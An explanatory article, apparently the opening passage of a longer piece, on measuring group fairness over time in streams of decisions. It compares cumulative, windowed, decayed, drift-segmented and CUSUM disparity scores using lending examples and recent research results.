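# Measuring and Maintaining Group Fairness over Time in Sequential Decisions and Data Streams

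## Why can one measurement not show whether a series of decisions is fair?

Banks, employers, courts and online platforms use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, release before trial or a place high on a page of results. Research on group fairness asks whether such a system treats groups of people differently on average. It compares outcomes between protected groups, meaning people who share an attribute such as sex or race, and expresses the difference as a number. (A separate line of work, on individual fairness, asks whether similar people get similar treatment.)

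Researchers have mostly measured fairness once, on a fixed set of past cases. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) calls this the static view, because it assumes that the people, their behaviour and the data do not change. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) points out that AIF360 and Fairlearn, two widely used open-source toolkits, also each report on a single evaluation at one point in time. Amazon, however, sells a service that recomputes bias scores on a schedule. The law requires somewhat more than a single measurement. According to *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026), New York City requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools every year. The European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification of the system, and its rules on monitoring after release do not specify what should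 trigger a review.

Suppose a lender decides on loan applications one by one and retrains its model every month on the loans it has made. On launch day, it measures the gap between two groups of applicants and finds it acceptable. The gap may no longer be acceptable by the ten-thousandth decision, because retraining may have changed the model.

### Four gaps and a table of decisions

Write $\hat{Y}=1$ when the lender approves an application, $Y=1$ when the applicant would repay, and $G$ for the applicant's group, $a$ or $b$. The demographic parity gap compares approval rates:

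$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b)$$

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison among people who would repay:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=b)$$

The predictive equality gap makes it among people who would default, so it compares how often the lender wrongly approves:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=b)$$

The rate in the second formula is the true positive rate, and the rate in the third is the false positive rate. Equalized odds requires both gaps to be zero, and people usually summarize it by the larger of the two in absolute value. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) used the name predictive equality in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, which is about decisions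 to detain defendants before trial. Some authors compute the predictive equality gap from correct rejections instead of wrongful approvals, which changes only its sign.

Here are 200 invented decisions. The table includes something no lender has, namely whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approvals among those who would repay | 48 | 28 |
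| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Approvals among those who would default | 8 | 12 |
| All approvals | 56 | 40 |

The demographic parity gap is 56/100 − 40/100 = 0.16. The equal opportunity gap is 48/60 − 28/40 = 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. The predictive equality gap is zero because the lender wrongly approves one in five future defaulters in each group. The equalized odds gap is 0.10.

So the same 200 decisions are perfectly even on one measure and quite uneven on another, and a more accurate model may not fix this. A lender that made no mistakes would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B. Its equal opportunity gap would be zero, but its demographic parity gap would rise to 0.20. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for this reason and because a lender can satisfy it by approving people carelessly. In the table, approving sixteen more people from group B at random would equalize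 the approval rates, but about thirteen of them would default. Defenders of demographic parity can answer that whether someone would repay is itself a product of past inequality, and no formula settles that disagreement.

### Decisions that arrive as a stream

The lender receives applications as a data stream, a sequence of cases that arrive one at a time or in batches and that nobody can store and revisit in full. It therefore never has a finished data set. A system that falls behind the stream must skip new cases or risk running out of memory (*Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift*, 2026).

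A data stream has no fixed test set to hold back, so researchers score stream models by test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation. The current model decides on a new application, the evaluator scores the decision once the outcome is known, and only then is the case used for training. Every score therefore comes from a case the model had not yet learned from. *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams* (Iosifidis, Zhang and Ntoutsi, 2021) uses a version in which the true outcome arrives before the next case. This is convenient for experiments but describes lending poorly, because a borrower may take years to repay or default. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) lists late outcomes, and outcomes that appear only for accepted applicants, among the ways streams break the assumptions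 of ordinary evaluation.

The distribution of cases can also change over time, which is called concept drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In virtual drift the inputs change, for example when the lender opens a branch in a university town and younger people with short credit histories start to apply. In real drift the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, so that people with the same income and credit history repay less often than they used to. The lender can detect a new mix of applicants from the application forms alone, but it generally needs outcomes to detect a change in who repays, so it finds out late. Either kind of drift can happen suddenly or over months, and an old pattern can return.

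### How a model that passed can later fail

The population can change while the model stays exactly as it was. Suppose that at launch 60% of applicants in each group would repay, and that the model approves 80% of future repayers and 20% of future defaulters in both groups. All four gaps are zero. Now a large employer of people in group B closes, and the share of group B that would repay falls to 40%. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analyse this situation with a short identity:

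$$\text{approval rate} = \pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of the group that would repay, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For group A the approval rate stays at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. For group B it drops to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. A demographic parity gap of 0.12 has opened although nobody touched the model, and the equal opportunity gap is still zero.

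Asiaee and Aryan prove that this is close to unavoidable. A fixed model can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a shift only if it cannot tell repayers from defaulters, or if the repayment shares of the two groups happen to move in one exact proportion. Their result that the error-rate gaps hold steady assumes that, within each group, repayers still look like earlier repayers and defaulters like earlier defaulters. If the plant closure leaves many people in group B with irregular incomes who still pay their debts, the model will start to reject them, and the equal opportunity gap will open as well. Disparities have also changed under a fixed system in practice. Liu found that in the southern suburbs of Chicago, the over-assessment of cheap homes for property tax shrank by nearly a fifth while no assessed value changed, mainly because prices in poorer neighbourhoods had risen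 faster.

Retraining is the obvious response to drift, but it can also open a gap between groups. The lender retrains to keep its overall accuracy up. In the table above, the model decides correctly on 80 people in group A and 76 in group B, or 78% overall. A new version that got 86 right in group A and 70 in group B would also score 78%, so a dashboard that tracked only overall accuracy would not show the wider gap. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed models of surgical risk over a decade and found that updates widened some gaps between groups, narrowed others and left others unchanged. The owner of a model may also change it after an outside audit, so the auditor needs to know which changes leave the audited property intact. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) starts from this problem.

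The lender's decisions also affect the data it will later learn from and be judged by, because it sees repayment only for the loans it grants. This problem is known as selective labels. With rejected applicants removed from the table, 48 people in group A and 28 in group B repaid, and the lender had approved all of them. The equal opportunity gap computed from the lender's records is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, although the true gap is 0.10. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that this version of the gap is zero under every policy, so it carries no information. Demographic parity avoids the problem because it can be computed without knowing who repaid.

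Retraining on the same records compounds the error because the twelve people in group B who were denied loans they would have repaid never enter the training data. Decisions can also change the applicants. A borrower who defaults on an unaffordable loan comes back with a lower credit score. The survey *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms* (Zhang and Liu, 2020) describes this feedback.

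### When a low gap is an artefact

A lender that rejects everyone or approves everyone has no gap between groups. Hardt and colleagues note that any constant decision trivially satisfies equalized odds. Similarly, a lender that approves at most 1% of each group cannot have a demographic parity gap above 0.01, however unfairly it chooses whom to approve.

This matters in practice because models drift towards constant answers by themselves under class imbalance, when one outcome is much rarer than the other. If 95% of applicants repay, a model that approves everybody is right 95% of the time, and an ordinary learning method gains little accuracy by identifying the other 5%. When the favourable outcome is the rare one, the same shortcut leads the model to reject nearly everybody.

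Iosifidis and colleagues observed this in an experiment on 311,367 New York police records, in which the task was to predict whether an offence was a felony and the groups were women and men. A decision tree that takes fairness into account as it grows had a demographic parity gap of −0.0007, which looks almost perfectly fair, but it identified only 0.37% of the felonies. Another learner had a gap of 0.0003 because it labelled nearly everything a felony. Both had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares they got right in each class) of about 50%, no better than guessing. A third method had a similarly small gap, 0.0002, but it found about half of the felonies and had a balanced accuracy of 62%, so one cannot distinguish the three methods by the gap alone.

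Rare outcomes cause another problem when the evaluator looks only at recent decisions. If the latest batch contains nobody from group B who would repay, the true positive rate for group B is zero divided by zero. Evaluation software often fills in 0 or 1 by default, and Prati and de Faria warn that these defaults produce artificial jumps on monitoring dashboards. If group A's rate is 0.80, filling in 0 for group B gives an equal opportunity gap of 0.80 and filling in 1 gives −0.20, though neither gap reflects how applicants were actually treated.

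A gap can also shrink because of a real change that helps nobody. The lender in the table could close its equal opportunity gap by turning away six more creditworthy people in group A, which would lower that group's approval rate among creditworthy applicants to 42/60 = 0.70 without giving anyone in group B a loan. For this reason, *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) recommends that auditors report each group's rates next to the gap. Doing so takes little effort and would have immediately exposed the police-records result.

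### What to measure, how surely, and how to keep it low

Cano and colleagues treat defining, monitoring and enforcing fairness over a sequence of decisions as separate problems. People who argue about whether a deployed system is fair often don't distinguish between them.

Measuring fairness requires choosing one of the gaps and a period to measure it over, such as the whole history (a cumulative score) or only the latest decisions (a windowed score). The period matters because a process can meet its target over the first 1,000 decisions but favour one group from the next decision onwards (Cano Córdoba, 2025, *Towards Responsible AI*).

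An estimate of the chosen quantity is more certain when it is based on more decisions. Cano Córdoba imagines a company that has interviewed three candidates from each of two groups and hired one from the first and two from the second. The gap in hiring rates is a third, but this is almost no evidence of bias, because a company that hired by tossing a fair coin would see a gap at least that large about 69% of the time. The same gap after 1,000 candidates, 500 from each group, would be more than ten standard deviations from what coin tosses produce. An observer with complete records can calculate the gap in past decisions exactly, but can only estimate an interval for the current model's tendency, which will govern decisions about the next thousand applicants.

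To keep the gap low, the lender can change how its model learns or add a component that overrides some decisions before they reach the applicant. Both methods depend on the measured gap. If the component stepped in only when the equal opportunity gap in the lender's own repayment records passed 0.05, it would never act, because the gap in those records is always zero.

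## How should a disparity between groups be added up over time?

A lender that has made 100,000 decisions can compute the gap between two groups over all of them, over the latest thousand, or over separate stretches of the record and then average the results. It can also give older decisions less weight. The same record can have a gap of zero or 48 percentage points, depending on the method.

### Four ways to keep count

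Let $n_g(t)$ be the number of applicants from group $g$ among the first $t$, and $s_g(t)$ the number of them whom the lender approved. The cumulative gap, which Iosifidis and colleagues introduced for data streams, is

$$D_{\text{cum}}(t) = \frac{s_a(t)}{n_a(t)+l} - \frac{s_b(t)}{n_b(t)+l}$$

The small constant $l$ prevents division by zero before both groups have appeared. As written, the formula gives cumulative demographic parity. For equal opportunity, the lender counts only applicants who would repay, and for predictive equality, only those who would default. The lender needs to keep only four running totals and can discard the applications, so the formula suits a stream.

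The constant $l$ distorts the first few scores, though the distortion shrinks as the totals grow. With $l=1$, a lender that has approved all ten of its applicants from group A and its only applicant from group B has a gap of 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41, although it has rejected nobody. The totals also include decisions by every version of the model since launch, so after several rounds of retraining the cumulative gap is a better measure of the lender's history than of its current model.

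The windowed gap covers only the latest $W$ decisions:

$$D_{W}(t) = \frac{s_a(t)-s_a(t-W)}{n_a(t)-n_a(t-W)} - \frac{s_b(t)-s_b(t-W)}{n_b(t)-n_b(t-W)}$$

To compute it, the lender has to store those $W$ decisions so that it can subtract each one as it leaves the window. The exponentially decayed gap avoids this. Each time somebody applies, the lender multiplies its old totals by a factor $\alpha$ slightly below 1 and then adds the new case:

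$$\tilde n_g(t) = \alpha\,\tilde n_g(t-1) + \mathbf{1}[G_t=g], \qquad \tilde s_g(t) = \alpha\,\tilde s_g(t-1) + \mathbf{1}[G_t=g,\ \hat Y_t=1]$$

$$D_{\alpha}(t) = \frac{\tilde s_a(t)}{\tilde n_a(t)} - \frac{\tilde s_b(t)}{\tilde n_b(t)}$$

With $\alpha=0.99$, a decision loses half its weight after 69 further decisions.

Prati and de Faria compare windows and fading for a classifier's counts of hits and errors. A windowed score can jump when a burst of unusual old cases drops out of the window, even if nothing unusual is happening at the time, whereas a faded score moves smoothly. They calculate that if cases are independent, a faded score varies about as much as a score from $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ equally weighted cases, which is 199 for $\alpha=0.99$. Neighbouring cases in real streams often resemble each other, which reduces this number. For a fixed model on a standard stream of electricity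 data with $\alpha=0.98$, the formula gives 99 cases, but their correction for this resemblance divides that by 8.8, leaving about 11. Part of the correction may reflect drift in the data, which they did not separate out.

The drift-segmented score is newer. Lammers, Hinder and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Aware Evaluation of Fair Stream Learning*, start from an ideal: take the gap at every moment and average it over the whole stream. Nobody can measure a gap at a single moment, when only one person is applying. They therefore cut the stream where the data change and let the gap within each segment stand for every moment in it. If segment $k$ contains $T_k$ of the $T$ decisions and has gap $D_k$, this gives

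$$D_{\text{seg}} = \sum_k \frac{T_k}{T}\,|D_k|$$

Because the formula drops the sign of each gap, a stretch that favours group A cannot offset a stretch that favours group B.

### The case for counting everything

Iosifidis and colleagues argue that gaps that look negligible at each point in time can add up to serious discrimination. They cite research on US wages, which found that Black and white college graduates earned similar pay when first hired but that the gap grew over the years. A lender that measures disparity separately each month could find a negligible gap every time and miss the cumulative effect.

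The argument is a good one, but the cumulative gap captures it only partly. Suppose the lender approves 50% of group A and 48% of group B every month for ten years. The monthly gap is 2 points, and the cumulative gap is also 2 points, because it is an average and does not grow. The number of people affected does grow. Iosifidis and colleagues have a formula for this too, namely the number of extra approvals in group B that would close the cumulative gap:

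$$n_b(t)\cdot\frac{s_a(t)}{n_a(t)} - s_b(t)$$

In the example, this shortfall grows from 20 approvals after 1,000 applicants from group B to 2,000 approvals after 100,000. Anyone worried about accumulated harm should probably ask for the shortfall as well as the gap.

The cumulative gap does offer precision because it uses every decision. A steady difference of 2 points is undetectable among 100 applicants but easy to detect among 100,000.

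Iosifidis and colleagues also ran experiments comparing FABBOO, their learning method that corrects for the cumulative gap, with a variant that corrects for the gap over blocks of 1,000 decisions. Over nine data sets, the cumulative demographic parity gap averaged 0.007 for FABBOO and 0.052 for the variant. They conclude that short-term correction lets discrimination build up.

The results do not quite support this. The test favored FABBOO because it measured the quantity FABBOO minimizes. More importantly, six of the nine data sets were in random order, so the mix of applicants hardly changed from block to block. When the mix is stable, the cumulative gap is close to the average of the gaps within blocks. On Adult, a set of US census records often used to test income prediction, the variant had a cumulative gap of 0.17, so its gaps within blocks must have averaged about 0.17 as well. The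 cumulative gap was large because the variant failed to keep the gaps within blocks small, not because small gaps accumulated. Iosifidis and colleagues attribute this failure to the variant's delayed adjustments.

### Gaps that cancel and gaps that appear from nowhere

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each group in each half of the year. In the first half, it approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. It then replaces its model and approves 40% of group A and 60% of group B in the second half. Over the year it has approved 1,000 of 2,000 applicants in each group, so the cumulative gap is zero, even though the approval rates differed by 20 percentage points in each half.

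A segmented score with a cut in July gives the correct 20 points. Windowed and decayed scores do too, except around the switch between models. With a window of 200 decisions, the score is zero about 100 decisions after the switch, when each model has made half of the decisions in the window. A decayed gap with $\alpha=0.99$ is zero 69 decisions after the switch.

The score of zero is defensible if what matters is how much credit each community received over the year, because the two received equal amounts. But the people in group B whom the lender turned away in spring are not the people it favoured in autumn. Lammers and colleagues object that anyone who sees only the final score cannot distinguish this lender from one that treated both groups alike throughout.

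The cumulative gap can also be large when no period has a gap at all:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period one | 720 of 900 approved (80%) | 80 of 100 approved (80%) | 0 |
| Period two | 20 of 100 approved (20%) | 180 of 900 approved (20%) | 0 |
| Both periods | 740 of 1,000 approved (74%) | 260 of 1,000 approved (26%) | 48 points |

This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The lender treated the groups identically in each period, but most of group B applied when approvals were scarce. This difference in timing explains the 48-point gap, but it doesn't necessarily make the gap an illusion or mean that one should always compare people who applied at the same time.

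Much work on long-term fairness uses simulations in which decisions affect later applicants. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, describe a family of measures from this work that compute a fairness quantity for each group at every step and add up the steps. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, criticize measures that add up stepwise gaps, because the sum can be zero even when the groups' overall approval rates differ widely. In their example, a bank first receives 100 applications from a red group and one from a blue group, and rejects them all. It then receives 100 from the blue group and one from the red group, and approves them all. The gap in approval rates is zero at each step, so the sum is zero, yet the bank has approved 100 of 101 blue applicants and only one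 of 101 red applicants.

Their example has a second part, which is the more persuasive one. Let the bank approve one red applicant in the first step and reject the red applicant in the second. The red group still has exactly one loan, but the sum of the stepwise gaps (blue minus red) has changed from 0 to −0.01 + 1 = 0.99. A decision about a red applicant counts a hundred times as much when that person applies alone as when 99 others apply alongside. Xu and colleagues call this temporal discrimination. They avoid it by adding up approvals and applications over all steps before dividing one by the other, as the cumulative gap does. (Their version can also discount later steps, so that early decisions weigh the most. In a decayed gap the latest decisions weigh the most.)

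The disagreement is about causes, which cannot be determined from approval counts. If the lender lost funding between the two periods, people in group B applied at an unlucky time, and the lender treated everyone who applied in the same period alike. If the lender tightened its rules because group B had started to apply, the 48-point disparity measures discrimination that the zero disparities within each period do not reflect.

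The lender can at least show how much of the cumulative gap comes from timing. Let $w_{g,k}$ be the share of group $g$'s applicants who applied in period $k$, and $r_{g,k}$ the group's approval rate in that period. Leaving out the constant $l$,

$$D_{\text{cum}} = \sum_k \bar w_k\,(r_{a,k}-r_{b,k}) \;+\; \sum_k (w_{a,k}-w_{b,k})\,\bar r_k$$

where a bar means the average of the two groups' values. The sum on the left collects the gaps within periods, and the sum on the right collects the effect of when each group applied. In the table, the gaps within periods contribute nothing and timing contributes 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.48. For the lender that switched models in July, timing contributes nothing and the gaps within periods are +0.10 and −0.10, which cancel. Prati and de Faria use the same algebra to separate a real change in a classifier's performance from a change in how common each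 class is.

### How much of a windowed gap is chance?

Short windows avoid most of the cancellation and most of the changing mix, but they contain few people. Suppose a window has 50 applicants from each group, and the lender approves each applicant with probability one half. The true gap is zero, but the observed gap, ignoring its sign, averages about 8 points. About one such window in 18 has a gap of 20 points or more, and the chance of at least one gap that large in twenty separate windows is about 69%.

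This chance gap shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of people, so with 500 applicants from each group it is still 2.5 points. It depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If 90 of the same 100 applicants are from group A and ten are from group B, the average chance gap rises to about 13 points.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that many common summaries of differences between groups are too large on average because of sampling noise. When two groups fare equally, for example, chance can push an absolute difference above zero but never below. For two groups, their result implies that the average squared gap equals the true squared gap plus the sampling variances of the two rates. In the window with 50 people per group, each variance is 0.25/50 = 0.005, so a lender with equal true rates should have an average squared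 gap of 0.01, which an analyst can subtract. On the Adult data, divided into many small groups, ordinary measures showed statistically significant disparities, but their corrected measure did not.

An analyst could instead keep the plus and minus signs when averaging gaps over windows, so that chance gaps in opposite directions cancel. But real gaps in opposite directions would cancel too, and the lender that switched models in July would again score zero.

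Equal opportunity requires still longer windows, because it compares only people who would repay. Prati and de Faria calculate that if cases arrive independently and a fraction $p$ of them are relevant to the comparison, a window of length $W$ contains no relevant cases with probability $(1-p)^W$. If creditworthy people from group B make up 2% of the stream, a window of 100 decisions contains none of them 13% of the time, and the lender needs a window of 228 decisions to bring this below 1%. If outcomes arrive after a fixed delay, the lender must lengthen the window by the number of decisions it makes during that delay.

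Real arrivals may be much less regular. In a simulation by Prati and de Faria, rare classes that each made up about 8% of cases arrived in bursts, and 58% of windows of 60 cases contained none of a given class. The formula for independent arrivals predicts less than 1%.

Lammers and colleagues tested how the choice of window affects fairness scores by running FABBOO on a drifting version of the Student data set, which contains school pupils' grades. They averaged the gaps over equal windows, varying the window length from 251 to 1,151 cases and the overlap between neighbouring windows from 0 to 500. The demographic parity score ranged from roughly 5.5 to 8 points and the equal opportunity score from roughly 2 to 9, so a developer could choose a window that gave a flattering result. Short windows raised scores through chance, while long ones could hide gaps in opposite directions. Overlap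 also affected the scores because it counts some people twice.

### Cutting the record where the data change

Lammers and colleagues prefer a method in which an algorithm chooses the cuts. The method reduces each case to its true outcome and protected attribute. With two outcomes and two groups, there are only four kinds of case, and the algorithm searches for points where their proportions change.

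To do so it uses a kernel, a function that measures how alike two cases are. Theirs is the Gaussian kernel $k(x,y)=\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2h^2)$, which equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they differ. For any way of cutting $n$ cases into $D$ segments, where segment $\ell$ has $n_\ell$ cases, the algorithm computes

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} k(x_i,x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{D}\frac{1}{n_\ell}\sum_{i,j\in\ell} k(x_i,x_j)$$

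This number is small when the cases within each segment resemble each other. For each number of segments up to some limit, the algorithm finds the cuts that make it smallest. An extra cut never makes the best value worse, so without a brake the algorithm would keep cutting. Arlot, Celisse and Harchaoui (2012), in *A Kernel Multiple Change-point Algorithm via Model Selection*, worked out a suitable penalty to add for each number of segments:

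$$\text{penalty}(D) = \frac{\beta D + \gamma \log N_D}{n}$$

Here $N_D$ is the number of ways to cut the record into $D$ segments. The algorithm estimates the constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the data, then picks the number of segments with the lowest total. To avoid false cuts, Arlot and colleagues designed the penalty so that the algorithm ignores changes that are small compared with the noise.

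The method has two limitations for a lender. It needs the whole record, including the outcomes, and its computing time grows with the square of the record's length. It therefore suits a review after the fact better than daily monitoring. It also doesn't use the model's decisions to choose the cuts. If the lender replaces its model in July while the applicants stay the same, the algorithm won't detect the change, and the opposite gaps before and after July will cancel within one segment.

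Lammers and colleagues tested the method on four streams that they adapted from *Realistic Benchmarks for Fair Stream Learning* (Lammers, Vaquet and colleagues, 2025), a set of artificial streams based on standard fairness data. They created drift by joining different streams, so they knew where the true changes were. They ran each experiment ten times and computed every score over the full stream, the detected segments and the true segments. Each cell below gives the three scores in that order.

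| | Adult, gender switch | Adult, debiasing | Student, boy support | Student, adjusted grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 3.12 / 28.42 / 28.43 | 0.19 / 3.49 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 1.04 / 2.07 | 0.74 / 2.40 / 2.40 |
| Disparate impact (1 minus the ratio of approval rates) | 6.71 / 101.99 / 102.13 | 0.37 / 7.10 / 7.18 | 1.14 / 1.14 / 2.26 | 0.86 / 2.82 / 2.81 |
| Equal opportunity | 4.98 / 74.97 / 75.07 | 1.47 / 6.55 / 6.57 | 1.03 / 1.03 / 2.06 | 0.91 / 3.08 / 3.08 |
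| Difference in false positive rates | 4.45 / 60.97 / 61.05 | 2.14 / 5.84 / 5.86 | 2.73 / 2.73 / 3.67 | 1.32 / 3.86 / 3.85 |

The demographic parity result for the gender switch is the clearest. The gap averaged 28 points within the true segments but only 3 points in the full-stream score, because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. The detected segments gave almost exactly the right value, as they did on the "debiasing" and "adjusted grades" streams.

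On the "boy support" stream, which had the weakest drift, the algorithm found no change that passed its threshold, so it treated the whole stream as one segment. The demographic parity score stayed at 1.04, about half of the 2.07 computed over the true segments. When the detector misses a change, the segmented score reverts to the cumulative one without any warning.

Chance may explain part of that difference, because shorter segments have larger chance gaps. Cutting a stream with no real gap into $m$ equal segments increases the average absolute gap by a factor of about $\sqrt m$. The streams had between three and six true segments, which gives a factor of roughly 1.7 to 2.4, and the observed factor on the "boy support" stream was 2. The score over the true segments could therefore be too high, and the detector's failure less serious than it looks. A control stream without drift would have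 helped to settle this, but Lammers and colleagues do not report one. The ninefold difference on the gender-switch stream is far too large to be due to chance.

Another reason for caution about the error-rate results for the gender switch is the equal opportunity score of 74.97 ± 71.53. If 71.53 is the standard deviation over the ten runs, it is impossibly large, because ten values between 0 and 100 cannot have a standard deviation above about 53. The corresponding demographic parity score, 28.42 ± 1.19, does not have this problem.

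Lammers and colleagues also set the number of cuts by hand, from zero to ten. Cuts beyond the true number hardly changed the score on the long gender-switch stream but changed it noticeably on the shorter stream with adjusted grades, as one would expect if chance gaps were growing. So the method requires choosing a threshold for cuts instead of a window, and the choice of threshold matters less on long streams with strong drift than on short ones.

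In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) raise the more basic objection that some streams have no correct place to cut. If a quantity's average rises in small steps, for example, each piece mixes earlier and later conditions wherever the stream is cut. In real streams, people usually don't know when the true changes happened, so they can't check a detector's cuts. Lammers and colleagues tested streams that change at known points and leave slower changes to later work.

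### Scores for getting worse

A developer may want to know before launch whether a gap is likely to grow. She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, present a tool that simulates a system and its surroundings many times and scores each simulated history, or trace. If a trace $T$ consists of snapshots $s_1,\dots,s_k$ and $F(s_i)$ is the size of the gap in snapshot $i$, the two main scores are

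$$\text{AvgInc}(T) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}F(s_i) - F(s_1), \qquad \text{MaxInc}(T) = \max_{i} F(s_i) - F(s_1)$$

She et al. recommend the average increase in disparity for studying a trend and the maximum increase for ruling out any severe episode. For example, gaps of 0.05, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.05 have an average increase of 0.05 and a maximum increase of 0.20, both measured from the first gap.

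Both scores subtract the initial gap, so a system whose gap stays at 0.30 scores zero on both. A system whose gap shrinks from 0.30 has a negative average increase. The scores are therefore useful for comparing designs, but they should be reported with the initial gap.

In 6,844 simulated traces of a lending system, the demographic parity gap grew by an average of 3.2 percentage points from start to end. In about 17% of the 768 combinations of settings, it grew by an average of at least 10 points. These figures follow from assumed rules for how credit scores respond to loans, and She and colleagues did not validate them against real lending.

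The maximum increase is better suited to simulations than to live data. A developer can repeat a simulation until the result settles, as She and colleagues do. But a lender has only one history, and the largest gap among many small windows may well be the largest only by chance.

For live monitoring, some researchers use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which really does add up small excesses. *KAISEN* (2026) applies it to models of clinical risk. The monitor computes the equalized odds gap $S_t$ between patients on Medicaid or without insurance and patients with commercial insurance, over rolling windows of 1,200 patients. It then updates

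$$C_t = \max\bigl(0,\; C_{t-1} + (S_t-\mu_0) - \kappa\bigr)$$

where $\mu_0$ is the average gap over eight baseline windows and $\kappa=0.005$ is a small allowance. The alarm threshold is at least 0.15. If the gap settles 2 points above its baseline, each window adds 0.015, and the sum reaches 0.15 after ten windows. A single comparison might dismiss those 2 points as noise every time.

The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long good stretch does not offset a later bad one, as it can with the cumulative gap. However, the sum never counts a gap that already existed in the baseline period. Narla avoids this by adding up the excess over a fixed limit of 0.1 plus a slack of 0.01. A gap of 0.13 sets off the alarm at the sixth observation, while a gap that stays at 0.10 never does. Narla tested the rule only on simulated shifts.

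### Which score answers which question

| Question | Score | Figure to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Have the two groups received equal treatment in total since launch? | Cumulative gap | The shortfall in approvals, and the part of the gap due to timing |
| Is the current model treating the groups differently? | Windowed or decayed gap | The number of people from each group, and the gap expected by chance |
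| How large was the gap at a typical moment, whichever group it favoured? | Drift-segmented average | The cuts, and the score with a few more or fewer of them |
| Has a small gap persisted long enough to need attention? | CUSUM | The baseline or limit it starts from |
| Could this design make the gap worse after launch? | Average or maximum increase over simulated traces | The initial gap, and the assumptions of the simulation |

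The lender does not have to choose a score in advance. If it stores each month's applicant and approval totals for each group, and adds repayment outcomes as they arrive, it can later use this very small file to compute cumulative gaps, gaps within monthly windows and the effect of timing. It can also split the history at any month in which it changed its model, without needing a detector to find the date.

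## Which past decisions must a fair decision take into account?

The scores in the previous section summarise past decisions. Under other definitions, the record of past decisions also restricts the next one. For example, whether a $5,000 loan is fair depends on what the lender gave similar people before. These definitions differ in how far back the lender must look and whether people who apply later also count.

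Several of these rules build on individual fairness (similar treatment for similar people), which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues expressed as a formula in 2012. Under the formula, the loans of any two applicants can differ by at most a constant $K$ times an agreed distance $d(c,c')$ between the applicants. Choosing the distance is hard because someone has to decide which attributes matter and how much, and every rule below that uses a distance has this problem.

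### The same treatment always, or never worse than before

Gupta and Kamble (2021), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, add time to the formula in two ways. Let $x_t$ be the size of the loan in round $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $c_t$ be the applicant. Fairness across time requires

$$|x_t - x_{t'}| \le K\,d(c_t,c_{t'}) \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and } t'$$

Fairness in hindsight keeps only the lower limit, and only with respect to earlier decisions:

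$$x_t \ge x_{t'} - K\,d(c_t,c_{t'}) \quad \text{for all } t' \le t$$

Suppose the largest possible loan is $10,000, an earlier applicant got $6,000, and a new applicant is similar enough that the formula allows a difference of $1,000. Fairness across time requires giving the new applicant between $5,000 and $7,000. Fairness in hindsight requires only that they get at least $5,000, so they could get the full $10,000. If they did, the earlier applicant would look badly treated in retrospect, but had no grounds for complaint when their own loan was decided.

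Because the distance between two identical applicants is zero, fairness across time fixes the loan for each kind of applicant permanently, while fairness in hindsight lets the loan rise but never fall. Gupta and Kamble compare fairness in hindsight to legal precedent, since a ruling binds later cases but seldom reopens earlier ones.

They prove that neither rule costs the lender anything in the long run if it already knows how likely each kind of applicant is to repay, because it can work out the most profitable individually fair policy once and apply it to everybody. The rules become expensive when the lender still has to learn who repays.

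### What the rules cost a lender that is still learning

Researchers measure this cost as regret, the difference between what the lender would have earned by using the best fair policy from the start and what it actually earned. If regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions $T$, the average shortfall per decision stays the same. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall shrinks towards zero.

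Under fairness across time, regret generally grows in proportion to $T$. Gupta and Kamble describe a bank that enters a new market without knowing whether younger applicants default more or less often than older ones. The bank must lend every later 18-year-old the same amount it lent the first, so it can never correct a bad first guess.

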